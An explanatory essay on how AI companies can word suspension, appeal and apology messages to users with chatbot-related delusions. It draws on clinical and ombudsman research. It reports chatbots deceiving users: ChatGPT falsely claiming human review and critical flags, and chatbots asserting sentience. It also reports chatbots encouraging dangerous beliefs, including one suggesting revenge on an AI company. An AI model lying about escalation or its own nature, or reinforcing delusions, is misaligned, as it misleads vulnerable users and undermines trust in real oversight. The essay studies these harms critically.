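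The false promises can also make honest messages less believable. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI's team is reviewing their case, then gets an email saying so. If they expect to see that statement 90% of the time when there is a review and 10% of the time when there isn't, the email raises their confidence to 90%. But if ChatGPT has already made the same promise falsely, they might expect to see the statement 60% of the time without a review. The same email would then raise their confidence to only 60%.

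These numbers are invented, and no study has measured the effect. Brooks did ask whether anyone had read his email, but the irrelevant reply he had just received is enough to explain why he asked. He also kept writing to the company, so he hadn't given up on it.

ChatGPT told Brooks that he was at the center of a high-severity incident with several critical flags. A user who still believed such a claim and then lost their account over an unrelated rule would naturally connect the two. If OpenAI truthfully told them that it had no record of any report, they would have to decide whether the chatbot or the company was wrong, and a person with persecutory beliefs might well conclude that the company was covering something up. A support agent who knows that ChatGPT invents reports can explain this before the user has to choose.

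Even lawyers can confuse what a chatbot says with what the company knows or admits. Good Morning America reports on a lawsuit over a man named Irwin, whose mother asked ChatGPT to assess what had gone wrong in his conversations. The suit presents ChatGPT's answer as an admission of "multiple critical failures". Brooks's complaint treats ChatGPT's summary of his ordeal as a sign that OpenAI knew what was happening to him, but a few paragraphs later it says ChatGPT made up its claims of human review. The later passage is the better guide, because ChatGPT could summarize the ordeal from details Brooks had typed into the conversation, and that doesn't mean any employee had seen them.

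### What has changed since

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress. The spokesperson mentioned referrals to professional help, stronger safeguards on sensitive topics and encouragement to take breaks. The statement did not address the invented reports or the support emails.

In August 2025 OpenAI announced that it would start sending conversations to human reviewers if the user indicated a risk of physical harm. This may protect some people, but it also makes ChatGPT's promises of human review harder to judge. In May such promises were always false, whereas now a reviewer might read the conversation, for reasons the user can't see.

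Brooks sued in November 2025, and his case joined a coordinated California proceeding on 3 February 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm* reports that another plaintiff, Paul Hebert, alleges OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025. If Hebert is right, Brooks was not the only user who struggled to reach a person. Neither lawsuit shows how OpenAI's support team performs today.

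### What 19 people's chat logs contain

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied chat logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages. One participant supplied almost a third of them. The researchers collected the logs through a survey for users who felt that a chatbot had harmed them and through Human Line. They left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so we can't use the sample to estimate how many chatbot users become deluded.

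The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, or labels for what a message contains. For example, one code marks messages in which the user endorses a delusion, and another marks messages in which the chatbot claims to have feelings or consciousness. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, then scored the messages against each relevant code.

To check the results, the researchers coded a sample of 560 items by hand. Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, however, it applied a label 49 times and the human majority did so only 25 times, so some of the study's percentages are probably too high.

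For the average participant, 15.5% of the participant's messages showed delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbot's messages implied that it was sentient. The sentience figure is the more reliable, since human raters accepted 13 of the 14 examples they checked. The code closest to the false reports in Brooks's case covers chatbots misrepresenting what they can do. Gemini applied it to about 37% of chatbot messages, but the raters accepted only 5 of 14 examples. That code also covers claims of physical sensation, so it doesn't measure how often chatbots promise a human review.

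In one log directly relevant to enforcement messages, a user discussing whether AI is sentient cited articles and the opinions of people they knew as evidence against it. The chatbot dismissed the evidence, then persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered "something they have worked very hard to suppress". In another message quoted in the study, a chatbot predicted that the user would be interviewed, monitored "a little", validated and eventually recruited.

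A user who has read messages like these already has an explanation for a suspension before it happens. The user in the earlier example, who saw a suspension as a sign of suppression, could easily have got that idea from a chatbot. If so, the company's short email has to counter what its own product told the user over weeks.

It is unclear how common this is, because none of the 28 codes covers what users believe about AI companies. But from reading the transcripts, Moore and colleagues had the impression that participants often feared someone would erase "their" chatbot, and that this fear contributed to delusions about the developers.

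### Captive, erased or killed

All 19 participants treated the chatbot as a person with feelings or moral status. Some designed rituals and coded messages to carry its memory between sessions and to check that they were still talking to the same being. One got the chatbot to write a text meant to preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards, and pasted it into successive conversations. For these users, even starting a new chat meant they might lose that being. If a routine update had changed the chatbot's tone, they might have concluded that they were talking to a different one.

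In the most alarming log, a man wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards. A participant who may be the same man believed OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The study does not identify what made the man think his girlfriend was dead. It could have been a model update, a refusal, a lost conversation or something unrelated to the company's actions.

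FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025) contains an FTC complaint from a ChatGPT subscriber who suspected that a support reply was punishment, though nothing in the complaint suggests that the subscriber was delusional. The subscriber had accidentally deleted their account in July, and OpenAI support refused to recover the data, explaining that it becomes inaccessible after deletion. The subscriber wrote that the refusal might be "retaliation for discovering unethical practices".

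The suspicion had some basis in fact. The subscriber had read in OpenAI's privacy policy that a court had ordered the company to retain user data, and couldn't see how that was consistent with permanent deletion. But a company can be legally required to keep data that its support staff can't restore to an account. A sentence explaining this would have removed the apparent contradiction for any reader, suspicious or not.

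The best-known case of a user believing that a company had killed an AI rests on press accounts. Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, reportedly came to believe in April 2025 that he had met a conscious entity inside OpenAI's software. He reportedly later believed that OpenAI had murdered her by removing her from the system. According to Nolan, who relies on reporting by Rolling Stone, Taylor told ChatGPT on 25 April that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT at first appeared to encourage him, but later urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

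Adler mentions a user whose death matches Taylor's and who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. If this was Taylor, he thought he was reaching the people he blamed for the killing, and he would have had reason to think their silence was deliberate. This is speculation, but it shows how a false belief about who receives a message could worsen a delusion about the company. Taylor may also be among the 19 participants, some of whom have appeared in the press, so his story and the logs may not be independent evidence.

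A man from upstate New York whom Michigan Public calls James believed that ChatGPT was alive and spent $900 on a computer setup to free it. He hid the project from OpenAI because "they could shut it down". If OpenAI had suspended his account then, for any reason, it would have looked to him as if the company had found out. James began to recover when he read a newspaper article about Brooks and recognized himself in it.

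None of these records shows a delusional user reacting to a ban or a limit on conversation length. The idea that such users would see either as censorship is an inference from what James feared and what the chatbots told people in the logs. The evidence about lost personas is stronger, because Taylor and the man in the logs both accused a company of killing one.

Grief over a lost chatbot is much more common than that, and doesn't require a delusion. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained that the new model was colder and mourned the sudden loss of their relationships (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models they relied on for their work.

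OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. In the chat-log study, that model accounted for 81% of the messages that researchers could trace to a particular model. The cases here all began before the retirement, so they can't show how deluded users reacted to it, but they suggest a difficulty in announcing a retirement. Telling users that the change applies to everyone should reassure those who fear that the company has singled them out. It won't reassure someone who believes that every persona is alive, because they would understand the announcement as a mass killing.

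## Psychiatric interviews: affirming, challenging or exploring a delusion

A user might ask an AI company why it killed the conscious being inside its chatbot. An employee who plays along may strengthen the belief, but if the employee replies that no such being existed, the user may stop listening or decide that the employee is part of a plot. Psychiatrists faced this problem long before AI companies did, and a few researchers have recorded how they handle it.

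Clinicians use "collusion" to mean speaking as if a delusion were true. Confrontation means telling a person directly that a delusion is false or a symptom. McCabe and Healey (2018), in *Miscommunication in Doctor–Patient Communication*, quote a clinician who struggled to find anything in between: "Do you confirm the patient's delusions or do you confront and challenge them?"

Confrontation usually fails to persuade, but losing a delusion can be dangerous. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* (González-Rodríguez and Seeman, 2020) describes a patient who was convinced that someone loved her. After antipsychotic treatment, she realized that it wasn't true and attempted suicide. A user who has spent months on what they believe is a world-changing discovery might also have a lot to lose.

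### Changing the subject

Some psychiatrists avoid both affirming and challenging a delusion by talking about something else. For *Engagement of Patients with Psychosis in the Medical Consultation* (2002), McCabe, Heath and colleagues filmed 32 routine appointments in London between seven psychiatrists and 32 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. Patients brought up their psychotic symptoms about as often as the doctors did (22 times against 21). But the doctors mostly asked how frequent or severe the symptoms were, while the patients wanted to discuss what they believed.

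One patient told his doctor that he was afraid and that people were against him because he was God. The doctor said "mm" and went on writing. After seven seconds of silence, he looked up and asked the patient's mother what she could tell him. Near the end of the appointment, the patient broke in to ask why people didn't believe him when he said he was God. The doctor asked, "What should I say now?" and laughed. He then told the patient that he was free to believe it and that other people were free not to.

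The doctor's final answer was quite good. It neither agreed nor argued with the patient, and he nodded. But he had to interrupt to get it, and the doctor laughed at him before giving it.

McCabe and Priebe argue in *Communication and psychosis* that when clinicians avoid discussing a delusion early on, open disagreement seems to follow later. The frantic email that followed OpenAI's login advice in *Doe v. OpenAI* may be a written example of this, though the missing subscription could also explain it.

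### Challenging the belief

Psychiatrists on an acute ward were much less hesitant to discuss delusions. Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014), in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, recorded the first long meetings between five psychiatrists and 14 patients in a hospital in Rome. Nine of the patients had persecutory delusions. The researchers found 296 passages in which a psychiatrist addressed a delusion. In 127, the psychiatrist asked what the patient believed and why. In 117, the psychiatrist questioned the belief by challenging it (76) or raising another explanation (41). The other 52 dealt with the patient's feelings, behavior or reasons for being in hospital.

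The study's abstract describes questioning the belief as less common than exploring its impact, but questioning accounted for more than twice as many passages.

Challenges sometimes put patients on the defensive. A psychiatrist asked one patient, who believed they brought bad luck, whether they might be exaggerating or mistaken, and the patient insisted, "I am not wrong at all." The psychiatrist also asked, more gently, whether anyone had said the patient brought bad luck or whether the patient was interpreting people's gestures. The patient replied by quoting what people had said. Even a mild question can prompt someone to go over the evidence for their belief.

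We don't know how often this happened, because Zangrilli and colleagues did not count defensive replies. They wrote that it happened "sometimes", which González-Rodríguez and Seeman changed to "often" in their summary of the study. Zangrilli and colleagues also had no data on how the patients did afterwards, so a defensive answer may have done no lasting harm.

Asking about the belief and its effects caused no such friction and could bring out urgent information. One patient who believed worms were eating their body revealed they had been putting hydrochloric acid on their skin.

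### An experiment with imaginary delusions

*The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation* (Lüllmann and Lincoln, 2013) compared confrontation with a more sympathetic response. At the University of Marburg in Germany, 82 students served as analogue patients, healthy people who imagine being ill. They heard a story about someone who comes to believe that others are persecuting them and tracing their phone and internet connections. The students imagined being that person and then met a clinician, played by a psychology student in a white coat.

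The clinician listened to each student's account and gave one of two randomly assigned responses. In the educating version, she said the belief wasn't real, gave rational arguments against it, and attributed it to a mental illness. In the normalizing version, she sympathized with the student's feelings, mentioned she sometimes felt watched herself, and cited research showing that such thoughts are common. Both versions ended with an offer of help.

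The researchers excluded three students who had imagined the wrong symptoms. The other 79 rated how willing they would be to accept treatment, on scales from 6 to 30.

| Willingness to accept | Educating | Normalizing | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any treatment from this clinician | 20.5 | 22.7 | 0.57 |
| Psychological treatment | 21.3 | 23.7 | 0.51 |
| Medication | 16.7 | 16.1 | 0.14 (not significant) |

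The first two differences are medium-sized by the usual standards. Each student then heard the other version, and between 70% and 80% said they trusted the normalizing clinician more and felt more comfortable with her.

Her tone of voice doesn't seem to explain this, because two independent raters listened to 30 of the recordings and found both versions equally friendly. Even so, 28 comments described the educating version as invalidating, offensive or denying, and none described the normalizing version that way. A company can't fix a message that tells someone they are ill just by making it sound warmer.

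However, seven students (about 9% of the sample) commented that the normalizing clinician had confirmed their paranoid thoughts, and others may have felt the same without writing it down. Lüllmann and Lincoln consider this a smaller risk than offending a patient, because people who feel believed don't necessarily become more certain of their beliefs, but the experiment didn't measure certainty. Avoiding offense may be the right priority at a first appointment, where the clinician wants the patient to accept treatment. A company that restores an account has more reason to worry about users who feel their delusions have been confirmed.

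Most of the participants were young women studying psychology, and people with real delusions might react differently. The educating version also combined an argument, a flat denial and a diagnosis, so it's unclear which of them caused the offense.

### A middle course

Most current advice recommends a middle course between colluding with a delusion and confronting it. There is no standard script, but recommendations from several sources can be combined into a rough sequence. A man might say, for example, that his neighbors are listening to his phone calls.

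The clinician begins by asking the patient what he has noticed, when it started and what he has done about it. The answers help her judge how certain he is of the belief and whether anyone is in danger. Mental Health First Aid International's *Psychosis* (2019), a guide for members of the public, recommends using the person's own terms, such as "your worries about your safety".

She then responds to the feeling without commenting on the claim. If he asks whether she believes him, she can give an answer González-Rodríguez and Seeman recommend, "I can certainly see your distress." In their example, a patient accuses a nurse of theft, and staff can agree that it is terrible not to be able to find something without agreeing that the nurse took it.

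If the interviewer needs to give her own view, she gives it calmly and as her own. The first-aid guide suggests telling someone who hears voices that "it's not like that for me", and telling a frightened person that you see no threat. It advises against trying to reason with the person about the delusion, speculating about a diagnosis, or using the word "psychosis".

Finally, they agree on something practical. The man might spend the night at his sister's and come back on Thursday, and they can arrange this without settling whether anyone has tapped his phone. Mental Health First Aid International advises helpers to say clearly what they are willing and able to do, to tell a paranoid person about each action before taking it, and to offer fewer options to someone struggling to decide.

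### How much of this has evidence behind it

The first-aid advice comes from a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements over several rounds to find out where they agree. Cottrill, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis*, recruited mental health professionals, people who had experienced psychosis, and carers. The 59 who finished all three rounds rated 515 statements. The guidelines include the 325 statements rated important or essential by at least 80% of the professionals and at least 80% of the panel of carers and people who had experienced psychosis.

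Nobody tested those statements on people with delusions. The study also shows why consensus can't settle a template's exact wording. The panel of patients and carers rejected a statement that first aiders should "suggest" professional help, but both panels accepted one that said "encourage". Either the difference between those words matters a lot, or the ratings were somewhat unstable.

González-Rodríguez and Seeman are frank about their own recommendations, which they say clinicians have validated only in individual patients and families.

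There is better evidence that psychiatrists can learn to talk to patients with psychosis more effectively. *Training to enhance psychiatrist communication with patients with psychosis* (McCabe, John and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial with 21 psychiatrists and 97 outpatients. Part of the training taught psychiatrists to acknowledge distressing experiences without trying to change the patient's beliefs. About five months after the first recordings, patients of the trained psychiatrists rated the relationship more highly than control patients did (d = 0.56, a medium effect).

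That result is promising but uncertain. Only 64 of the patients remained at follow-up, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.01 to 0.41, so the true effect could be close to zero. The training also included three hours of group sessions a week for four weeks and covered medication and goal-setting, so the trial can't isolate the effect of leaving beliefs alone.

### Therapists do question delusions

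According to *10 misconceptions about CBT for psychosis*, early studies of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) showed that it was safe to talk to people about their psychosis, though many clinicians used to think that discussing a delusion was too dangerous. CBT for psychosis aims mainly to make symptoms less distressing and less absorbing, and to help people function better.

NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, recommends offering CBT to everyone with psychosis or schizophrenia. The therapy includes re-evaluating the person's beliefs, and it can start while they are acutely ill. But NICE calls for at least 16 planned one-to-one sessions with a competent therapist who has regular supervision. NICE considered another psychological treatment, meta-cognitive therapy, in *July 2025 exceptional surveillance of psychosis and schizophrenia in adults* (2025) and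 left the guideline unchanged.

A therapist who questions a belief in the sixth session knows the patient and will see them again the next week. Zangrilli and colleagues suggest leaving such questions for later meetings for much the same reason. A support agent who questions a belief in a single email is attempting the hardest part of CBT without any of the preparation.

### Patients whose delusions involve a chatbot

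Clinicians have begun to adapt this approach to patients who use chatbots heavily. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with psychosis who spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah. It agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip his medication.

His clinicians avoided debating whether Noah was right. They told him they were concerned that the chatbot's advice to stop his medication had put his health at risk. Over four weekly sessions, they explained that chatbots tend to agree with their users and can reinforce unsafe beliefs. They also drew up a plan with him to delete his chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only for short, supervised tasks.

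His conviction weakened over about three months, but he had also switched to long-acting injections of his medication, so we can't tell from this case how much the conversations helped. The most useful detail for an AI company is that the clinicians named a specific piece of advice and the harm it could do, which he could accept without first giving up his beliefs about Noah.

He also helped decide the limits. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, likewise recommends exploring with patients a plan to restrict chatbot access during acute illness. A suspension may reduce a person's chatbot use just as much, but the company imposes it and the user finds out afterwards. Clinical experience with agreed limits is therefore weak evidence of how people react to a ban.

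Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, advise clinicians to consider reading chat excerpts with the patient. They also ask chatbot companies to explain when and why their safeguards activate, which is close to a recommendation about enforcement messages, but they don't propose any wording. Au Yeung and colleagues hope that treatment guidelines will be written specifically for AI-associated delusions.

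### What carries over to an email

A clinician can change a sentence halfway through. McCabe and Healey describe a psychiatrist who asked a recently bereaved patient how things had been, then reworded the question to acknowledge how much of the patient's day had revolved around their mother. Conversation analysts call this self-repair. Speakers often do it because they notice the listener frown, look away or fail to nod. In the 2016 training trial, the trained psychiatrists used it 44% more than the control group.

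A template's wording is fixed, and nobody at the company sees how the reader reacts. The company can't use it to ask what the user believes and adapt to the answer, or to build trust over several meetings, so the exploring part of the middle course is mostly lost.

Email has some advantages over an interview. Several people can check a template before anyone receives it, there are no awkward laughs or long silences, and the user can reread the message when they are calmer. But they can also read it late at night, forward it, or ask a chatbot what it really means, so an ambiguous phrase may do more damage in writing than in speech.

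Most of the advice that still applies is about what to leave out. This table shows invented replies to a user who appeals a suspension by claiming that they have found a cure for cancer and that the company is hiding it.

| Possible reply | How it compares with the clinical advice |
|---|---|
| "We recognize the importance of your research." | Collusion, from someone who hasn't assessed the research |
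| "You have not found a cure." | Confrontation, which invites the user to defend the claim |
| "Your messages suggest that you may be unwell." | A diagnosis from someone who can't make one |
| "We checked whether your account broke our rules. We did not assess your research." | Neither agrees nor argues |

The last reply doesn't answer the accusation that the company is hiding a cure. The clinical advice needs adjusting here because a clinician usually has no special knowledge of whether the neighbors tapped the phone, whereas the company knows why it suspended the account. It can state the reason once, as a fact about its own conduct, much as a first aider can say that they see no threat. If the user disputes it, sending more arguments would start the kind of debate the guidance warns against.

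Acknowledging feelings is also harder in a template. "I can see your distress" is untrue when the writer can't see the recipient, and it would puzzle the many recipients who are merely annoyed. The company can instead acknowledge what it did, such as cutting off the user's access to a service they pay for. Mental Health First Aid International recommends apologizing when something you did has upset the person, and avoiding remarks that trivialize their situation. OpenAI apologized, but the phrase "any inconvenience" trivialized the user's situation.

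The first-aid guide tells helpers not to threaten consequences to change a person's behavior. This advice can't carry over to warning notices, because that is more or less their purpose. A company enforcing its rules can only state the rule and the consequence calmly, and avoid repeating the threat.

Explaining the practical next step is the part of a psychiatric interview that carries over best to email. González-Rodríguez and Seeman cite a study in which most patients preferred psychiatrists to open a first meeting by explaining what it would involve and what they expected of the patient. In an email, "We will email you our decision by Friday, and you don't need to do anything before then" gives a worried reader less to puzzle over than a promise to review the case carefully. The company has to meet that deadline, since someone who already suspects a plot will notice if it doesn't.

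An email can also allow a slow form of repair by letting the user ask what it meant. In one study that McCabe and Healey describe, patients who more often corrected their psychiatrist or asked for clarification were more likely to be following their treatment six months later. This doesn't prove that clarification helps, because engaged patients may do both. Still, a company can find out that someone has misread its message if it accepts replies and a person reads them. Allan Brooks wrote back to OpenAI several times before a person read his messages.

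## Complaint offices: writing and apologising to people with fixed grievances

The closest precedent for enforcement messages is the advice written for complaint offices. Unlike psychiatrists, who mostly talk to their patients, these offices have to write to people, some of whom believe the office is part of a plot against them. An ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about public bodies, sends acknowledgments, refusals, final decisions and corrections, much as an AI company does when a user appeals.

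*Vexatious Litigants and Unusually Persistent Complainants and Petitioners* (Mullen and Lester, 2006), a forensic psychiatry paper, describes querulous behavior, the unusually persistent pursuit of a personal grievance in a way that seriously harms the person complaining. One patient began by complaining about minor errors in his mortgage papers, which had probably been to his advantage. Over about five years he came to blame the bank's managers, the banking ombudsman, judges, his wife, the prime minister and the secret services. By then he was bankrupt and living alone, and he had made bomb threats.

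Only some querulous people are deluded. About a third of those Mullen and Lester describe believed that a conspiracy was spying on them and constantly obstructing them. The grievances almost always started from a real injustice, however small. The delusions in the chatbot cases usually had other origins, but a wrongful suspension could give a deluded user a real grievance too.

### Polite replies kept as proof

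Among querulous people, those who petition politicians and heads of state most resemble ChatGPT users who believe they have made a world-changing discovery. Mullen and Lester had the impression that this group included more severely psychotic people than the other groups did. The politician's staff typically reply with a bland, standard expression of interest and goodwill. Recipients often treasure these letters as support for their cause, or come to expect more help and start harassing the politician when it doesn't arrive. People who work with the querulous get used to being shown letters from ministers or royalty as the ultimate proof.

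This is the best evidence that a harmless-looking template can feed a delusion, even when the people who drafted it didn't mean to endorse anything. However, it is based on two clinicians' experience, and they give no figures.

Complainants may also publish what they receive. The NSW Ombudsman's *Communication and unreasonable conduct*, part of a manual for complaint staff in the Australian state of New South Wales, describes a man whose website about his former employer's safety record had more than 60 links to his correspondence. He had altered some of the letters to draw attention to particular sentences, and added typed or scribbled replies. A company should therefore check how each sentence of a template reads alone. If a user published only the opening line of a refusal, "Thank you for raising this important matter", readers could take it as an endorsement.

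### Replying to a delusional claim

The NSW Ombudsman recommends that staff respond to delusional claims much as psychiatrists advise, by acknowledging the person's distress without agreeing, arguing or telling them they need help. Its manual also suggests refusing on the grounds that the office can't act without clear evidence, a reason that applies whether or not the belief is true.

Staff should also look for a legitimate complaint alongside the delusion. A man who thinks aliens are following him may still have received the wrong bill. The NSW Ombudsman's *Strategies for managing unreasonable arguments* advises asking specific questions about evidence before dismissing anything, and dealing with the reasonable part of a complaint while declining the rest. Mullen and Lester describe a television salesman in Finland who reported in 1977 that his employer was involved in large-scale tax evasion.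 Doctors diagnosed him with querulous paranoia, and the authorities committed him for compulsory treatment. His allegations later proved true.

Asking a chatbot user for evidence could backfire. Mullen and Lester describe patients who arrived with suitcases full of documents, and the man in *Doe v. OpenAI* was producing scientific papers faster than he could read them. A company that asks such a person for "any evidence that supports your appeal" will receive documents like these. It could instead ask which message it misunderstood and what the user meant, which is all the reviewer needs to know.

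When someone sees connections that clearly aren't there, the NSW Ombudsman's manual advises staff to acknowledge the person's view and say they have reached "a different but equally valid viewpoint". This avoids an argument, but it seems unwise because it tells someone with a delusion that a public office considers their view valid. "We have reached a different conclusion" is just as polite and doesn't endorse the delusion. The manual's advice on words to avoid is better. It tells staff never to call an issue "trivial", "frivolous" or "vexatious", because the person will feel insulted and the dispute will get worse.

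### How to refuse and stop writing

The NSW Ombudsman recommends that the first decision letter be full enough to make sense to someone who has read nothing else. It should cover what the person complained about, what the office investigated and how, what it did not investigate and why, and the reasons for the outcome. If a review upholds the decision, the second letter should be brief, because a long one gives the person more details to dispute.

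OpenAI's refusal of the appeal in August 2025 was brief. That would have been justified if the user had already received a full explanation, but the suspension notice had given only a category.

The manual also suggests putting the decision at the end of the first letter, so that the person reads the reasons before getting angry. This may suit a letter of several pages, but a six-sentence email has little to skip, and a frightened reader shouldn't have to search for the outcome.

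The NSW Ombudsman's manual *Managing unreasonable conduct by a complainant* (2021) recommends allowing one review if the person explains what the office got wrong or supplies new information that justifies it. After the review, the office tells the person that it will read and file further letters on the subject but won't acknowledge them unless they raise a valid new issue or provide substantial new evidence.

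That warning is useful for users who find meaning in silence, as the man in *Doe v. OpenAI* did. Once warned, they should expect silence whether or not there is a plot, so silence is much weaker evidence of one.

It is less clear who should sign the final letter. The NSW Ombudsman wants a senior manager's name on it, to show that there is no point in going higher. But its manual warns against passing complaints to managers on demand, because this can give people a false idea of how important their issue is. A user with grandiose beliefs might see a vice president's review as a sign of the case's importance. A company could instead write, "A second reviewer, who was not involved in the first decision, has checked your case." This shows that the review was independent without suggesting that the case reached the top of the company.

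### One contact or a team

The NSW Ombudsman recommends having a single contact person when someone approaches several employees in the hope of a better answer. Any other employee who gets a call should find out who is handling the case and send the caller back to them. This prevents contradictory replies, which a suspicious person could take as proof that somebody is lying.

Mullen and Lester think assigning one employee works with people who are merely difficult but not with the querulous, who focus all their hopes and frustrations on that employee and put too much strain on them. They prefer a small trained group, and add that most querulous people won't be surprised to hear that their claim is important and complex enough to need a group of experts. That may be true, but a company should not say this to a user who thinks they have broken the world's encryption.

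An AI company can combine the two approaches by giving the user one reply address and case number and having a small team answer from a shared record of every message. The user gets consistent answers, and the company doesn't have to tell them how many people are involved.

### When a message contains a threat

Threats need a different route from the ordinary appeals queue. The NSW Ombudsman tells staff to contact the police or the mental health unit at the nearest hospital if they fear for the safety of the complainant or anyone else. Mullen and Lester argue that an organization should never ignore a threat and should always consider prosecution. They report knowing of several cases of serious or fatal violence in which the person had first made clear and specific threats.

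They also summarize a study that compared 52 unusually persistent complainants with a matched control group. The persistent complainants often threatened staff, which nobody in the control group did. The threats were usually conditional, such as "If you do not, then...", and threats of suicide often took the same form. Staff rarely acted on the threats, although some staff members were frightened.

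A company that stops answering a user still has to read what the user sends, and it may also have to stop naming employees. After a client murdered a staff member, New Zealand's accident compensation agency began seeing persistently threatening clients in special facilities with security staff or police present, and it hid the identities of the staff handling their claims.

### How much testing the advice has had

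Australasian ombudsman offices tested the manual's framework for 12 months in 2007. The NSW Ombudsman later held focus groups with about 180 staff from 80 organizations, who confirmed that it was a primary tool for responding to unreasonable conduct. The Queensland Ombudsman (2023) tells agencies to read its own guide alongside the NSW manual.

But the staff were judging whether the advice helped them do their jobs. The manual reports no comparison with offices that worked differently and no measurement of complainants' beliefs before and after a letter. It also isn't independent of the psychiatric work, since Lester and Mullen (2008) told a parliamentary inquiry in the state of Victoria that they were working with the ombudsman offices on ways to manage these complainants.

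Mullen and Lester report that, in the study of 52 complainants, offices had at first handled the persistent complainants' cases no differently from those of the control group. Many of the persistent complainants' first letters already had features typical of querulous writing, such as heavy underlining, capitals and many pages of attachments. This suggests that what people bring to a dispute matters more than how an office first treats them, so better wording may help less than providers hope. However, Mullen and colleagues got their data from questionnaires completed by complaints officers, who may not be the best judges of how well a complaint was handled.

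At a later hearing of the same inquiry, a witness from the Mental Health Legal Centre objected to reviving the idea of querulous paranoia (Parliament of Victoria, 2008). The witness regarded "unusually persistent" as a modern way of calling people annoying, and argued that many disputes would not escalate if someone, especially a lawyer, gave people more time early on. Neither side had a trial to settle the question. Mullen and Lester also acknowledge that there were no trials of treatment for querulous behavior, and little evidence beyond case reports.

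### Admission, regret and repair

People use "apology" for several things that a company can do separately: admit an error ("we suspended your account by mistake"), express regret ("we are sorry"), or offer repair ("we have refunded this month's payment"). The NSW Ombudsman's *Apologies Guide* (2024) defines an apology as regret plus an acknowledgment of fault, and calls it partial if either is missing. The NSW manual also lists an explanation of the cause and some form of repair as parts of an effective apology.

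Each part of an apology can fail on its own. In its apology of 29 August 2025, OpenAI admitted an error and expressed regret, but it didn't identify the error, and its repair didn't cover the user's paid subscription.

A bad apology can be worse than none. The Victorian Ombudsman's *Apologies guide* describes apologies so bureaucratic that they make people angrier. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *How to deliver an effective apology* warns against general apologies such as "I am sorry for what occurred", which don't identify the problem.

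### Experiments with full and partial apologies

The best-known experiments are by Jennifer Robbennolt, an American law professor. In the first, 145 university employees imagined that a neighbor on a bicycle had hit them and broken their arm. The neighbor offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. Some participants read that the neighbor hadn't apologized, some that the neighbor was sorry they were hurt, and some that the neighbor was sorry and accepted full blame. Other groups also read about different rules on whether a court could hear the apology.

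| Apology | Would accept the offer | Would reject it | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| Regret only | 35% | 25% | 40% |
| Regret and admission of fault | 73% | about 14% | about 14% |

The full apology also made participants less angry, with an average rating of 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.7 after the partial apology, which expressed only regret. But the percentages in the table suggest that each group had only 20 to 22 people, so the rise in acceptance from 52% to 73% represents about five people. When Robbennolt included the groups that had read about court rules, the difference in acceptance between full and partial apologies was no longer significant.

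In a second experiment with 361 people, she varied how badly the cyclist had hurt them and how clearly the cyclist was to blame. This time, the type of apology had no significant effect on whether people accepted the offer, but full apologies still improved their opinion of the cyclist. When the cyclist was clearly at fault, participants thought regret alone was no more adequate than no apology, and that the cyclist was less likely to be careful in future. When the fault was less clear, regret alone seemed better than nothing.

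Robbennolt (2006), in *Apologies and Settlement Levers*, found that apologies can make injured people more open to settling, though the wording and circumstances may matter a lot. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports that in a survey of more than 550 people, apologies generally reduced the amount of money people wanted, and apologies that accepted fault reduced it more than those that only expressed sympathy.

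The NSW Ombudsman also cites experiments in favor of full apologies, but secondhand, through a law article. These are probably Robbennolt's experiments, since the results look very much the same. The Ombudsman's summary, that people were "far more likely" to settle after a full apology, is too strong given the second experiment.

These findings suggest that regret alone won't satisfy a user who knows they broke no rule, because they see the company as clearly at fault. But the experiments did not specifically recruit people with psychosis. They measured money, anger and opinions of the person apologizing, but none measured whether an apology for one thing made people more certain of something else, which is the main concern when a company apologizes to someone with a delusion.

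### An apology for one named error

The NSW Ombudsman says one benefit of a full apology is that it acknowledges "that the recipient was indeed right". For most people, this is what an apology should do. *Parties' Perceptions of Apologies*, a study of discrimination and harassment complaints, found that some complainants valued even an apology ordered by an outside authority, because it vindicated their complaint. If a company suspends someone's account by mistake, that person deserves the same vindication, whatever else they believe.

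A user who is wrong about nearly everything else may still be right that the suspension was a mistake. If the company writes only "we were wrong, and we are sorry", a user with a grandiose delusion can take the apology as confirmation of the delusion. If the company admits nothing when it has made a mistake, it treats the user unfairly and gives a suspicious user a good reason to distrust it.

Limiting an apology to a named error can help a provider avoid reinforcing a user's delusion. The NSW Ombudsman advises organizations that are only partly responsible to clearly describe the specific conduct they are apologizing for, and in its manual it tells staff never to accept responsibility for things that aren't theirs. This advice was not designed to contain delusions, so applying it to them is an inference.

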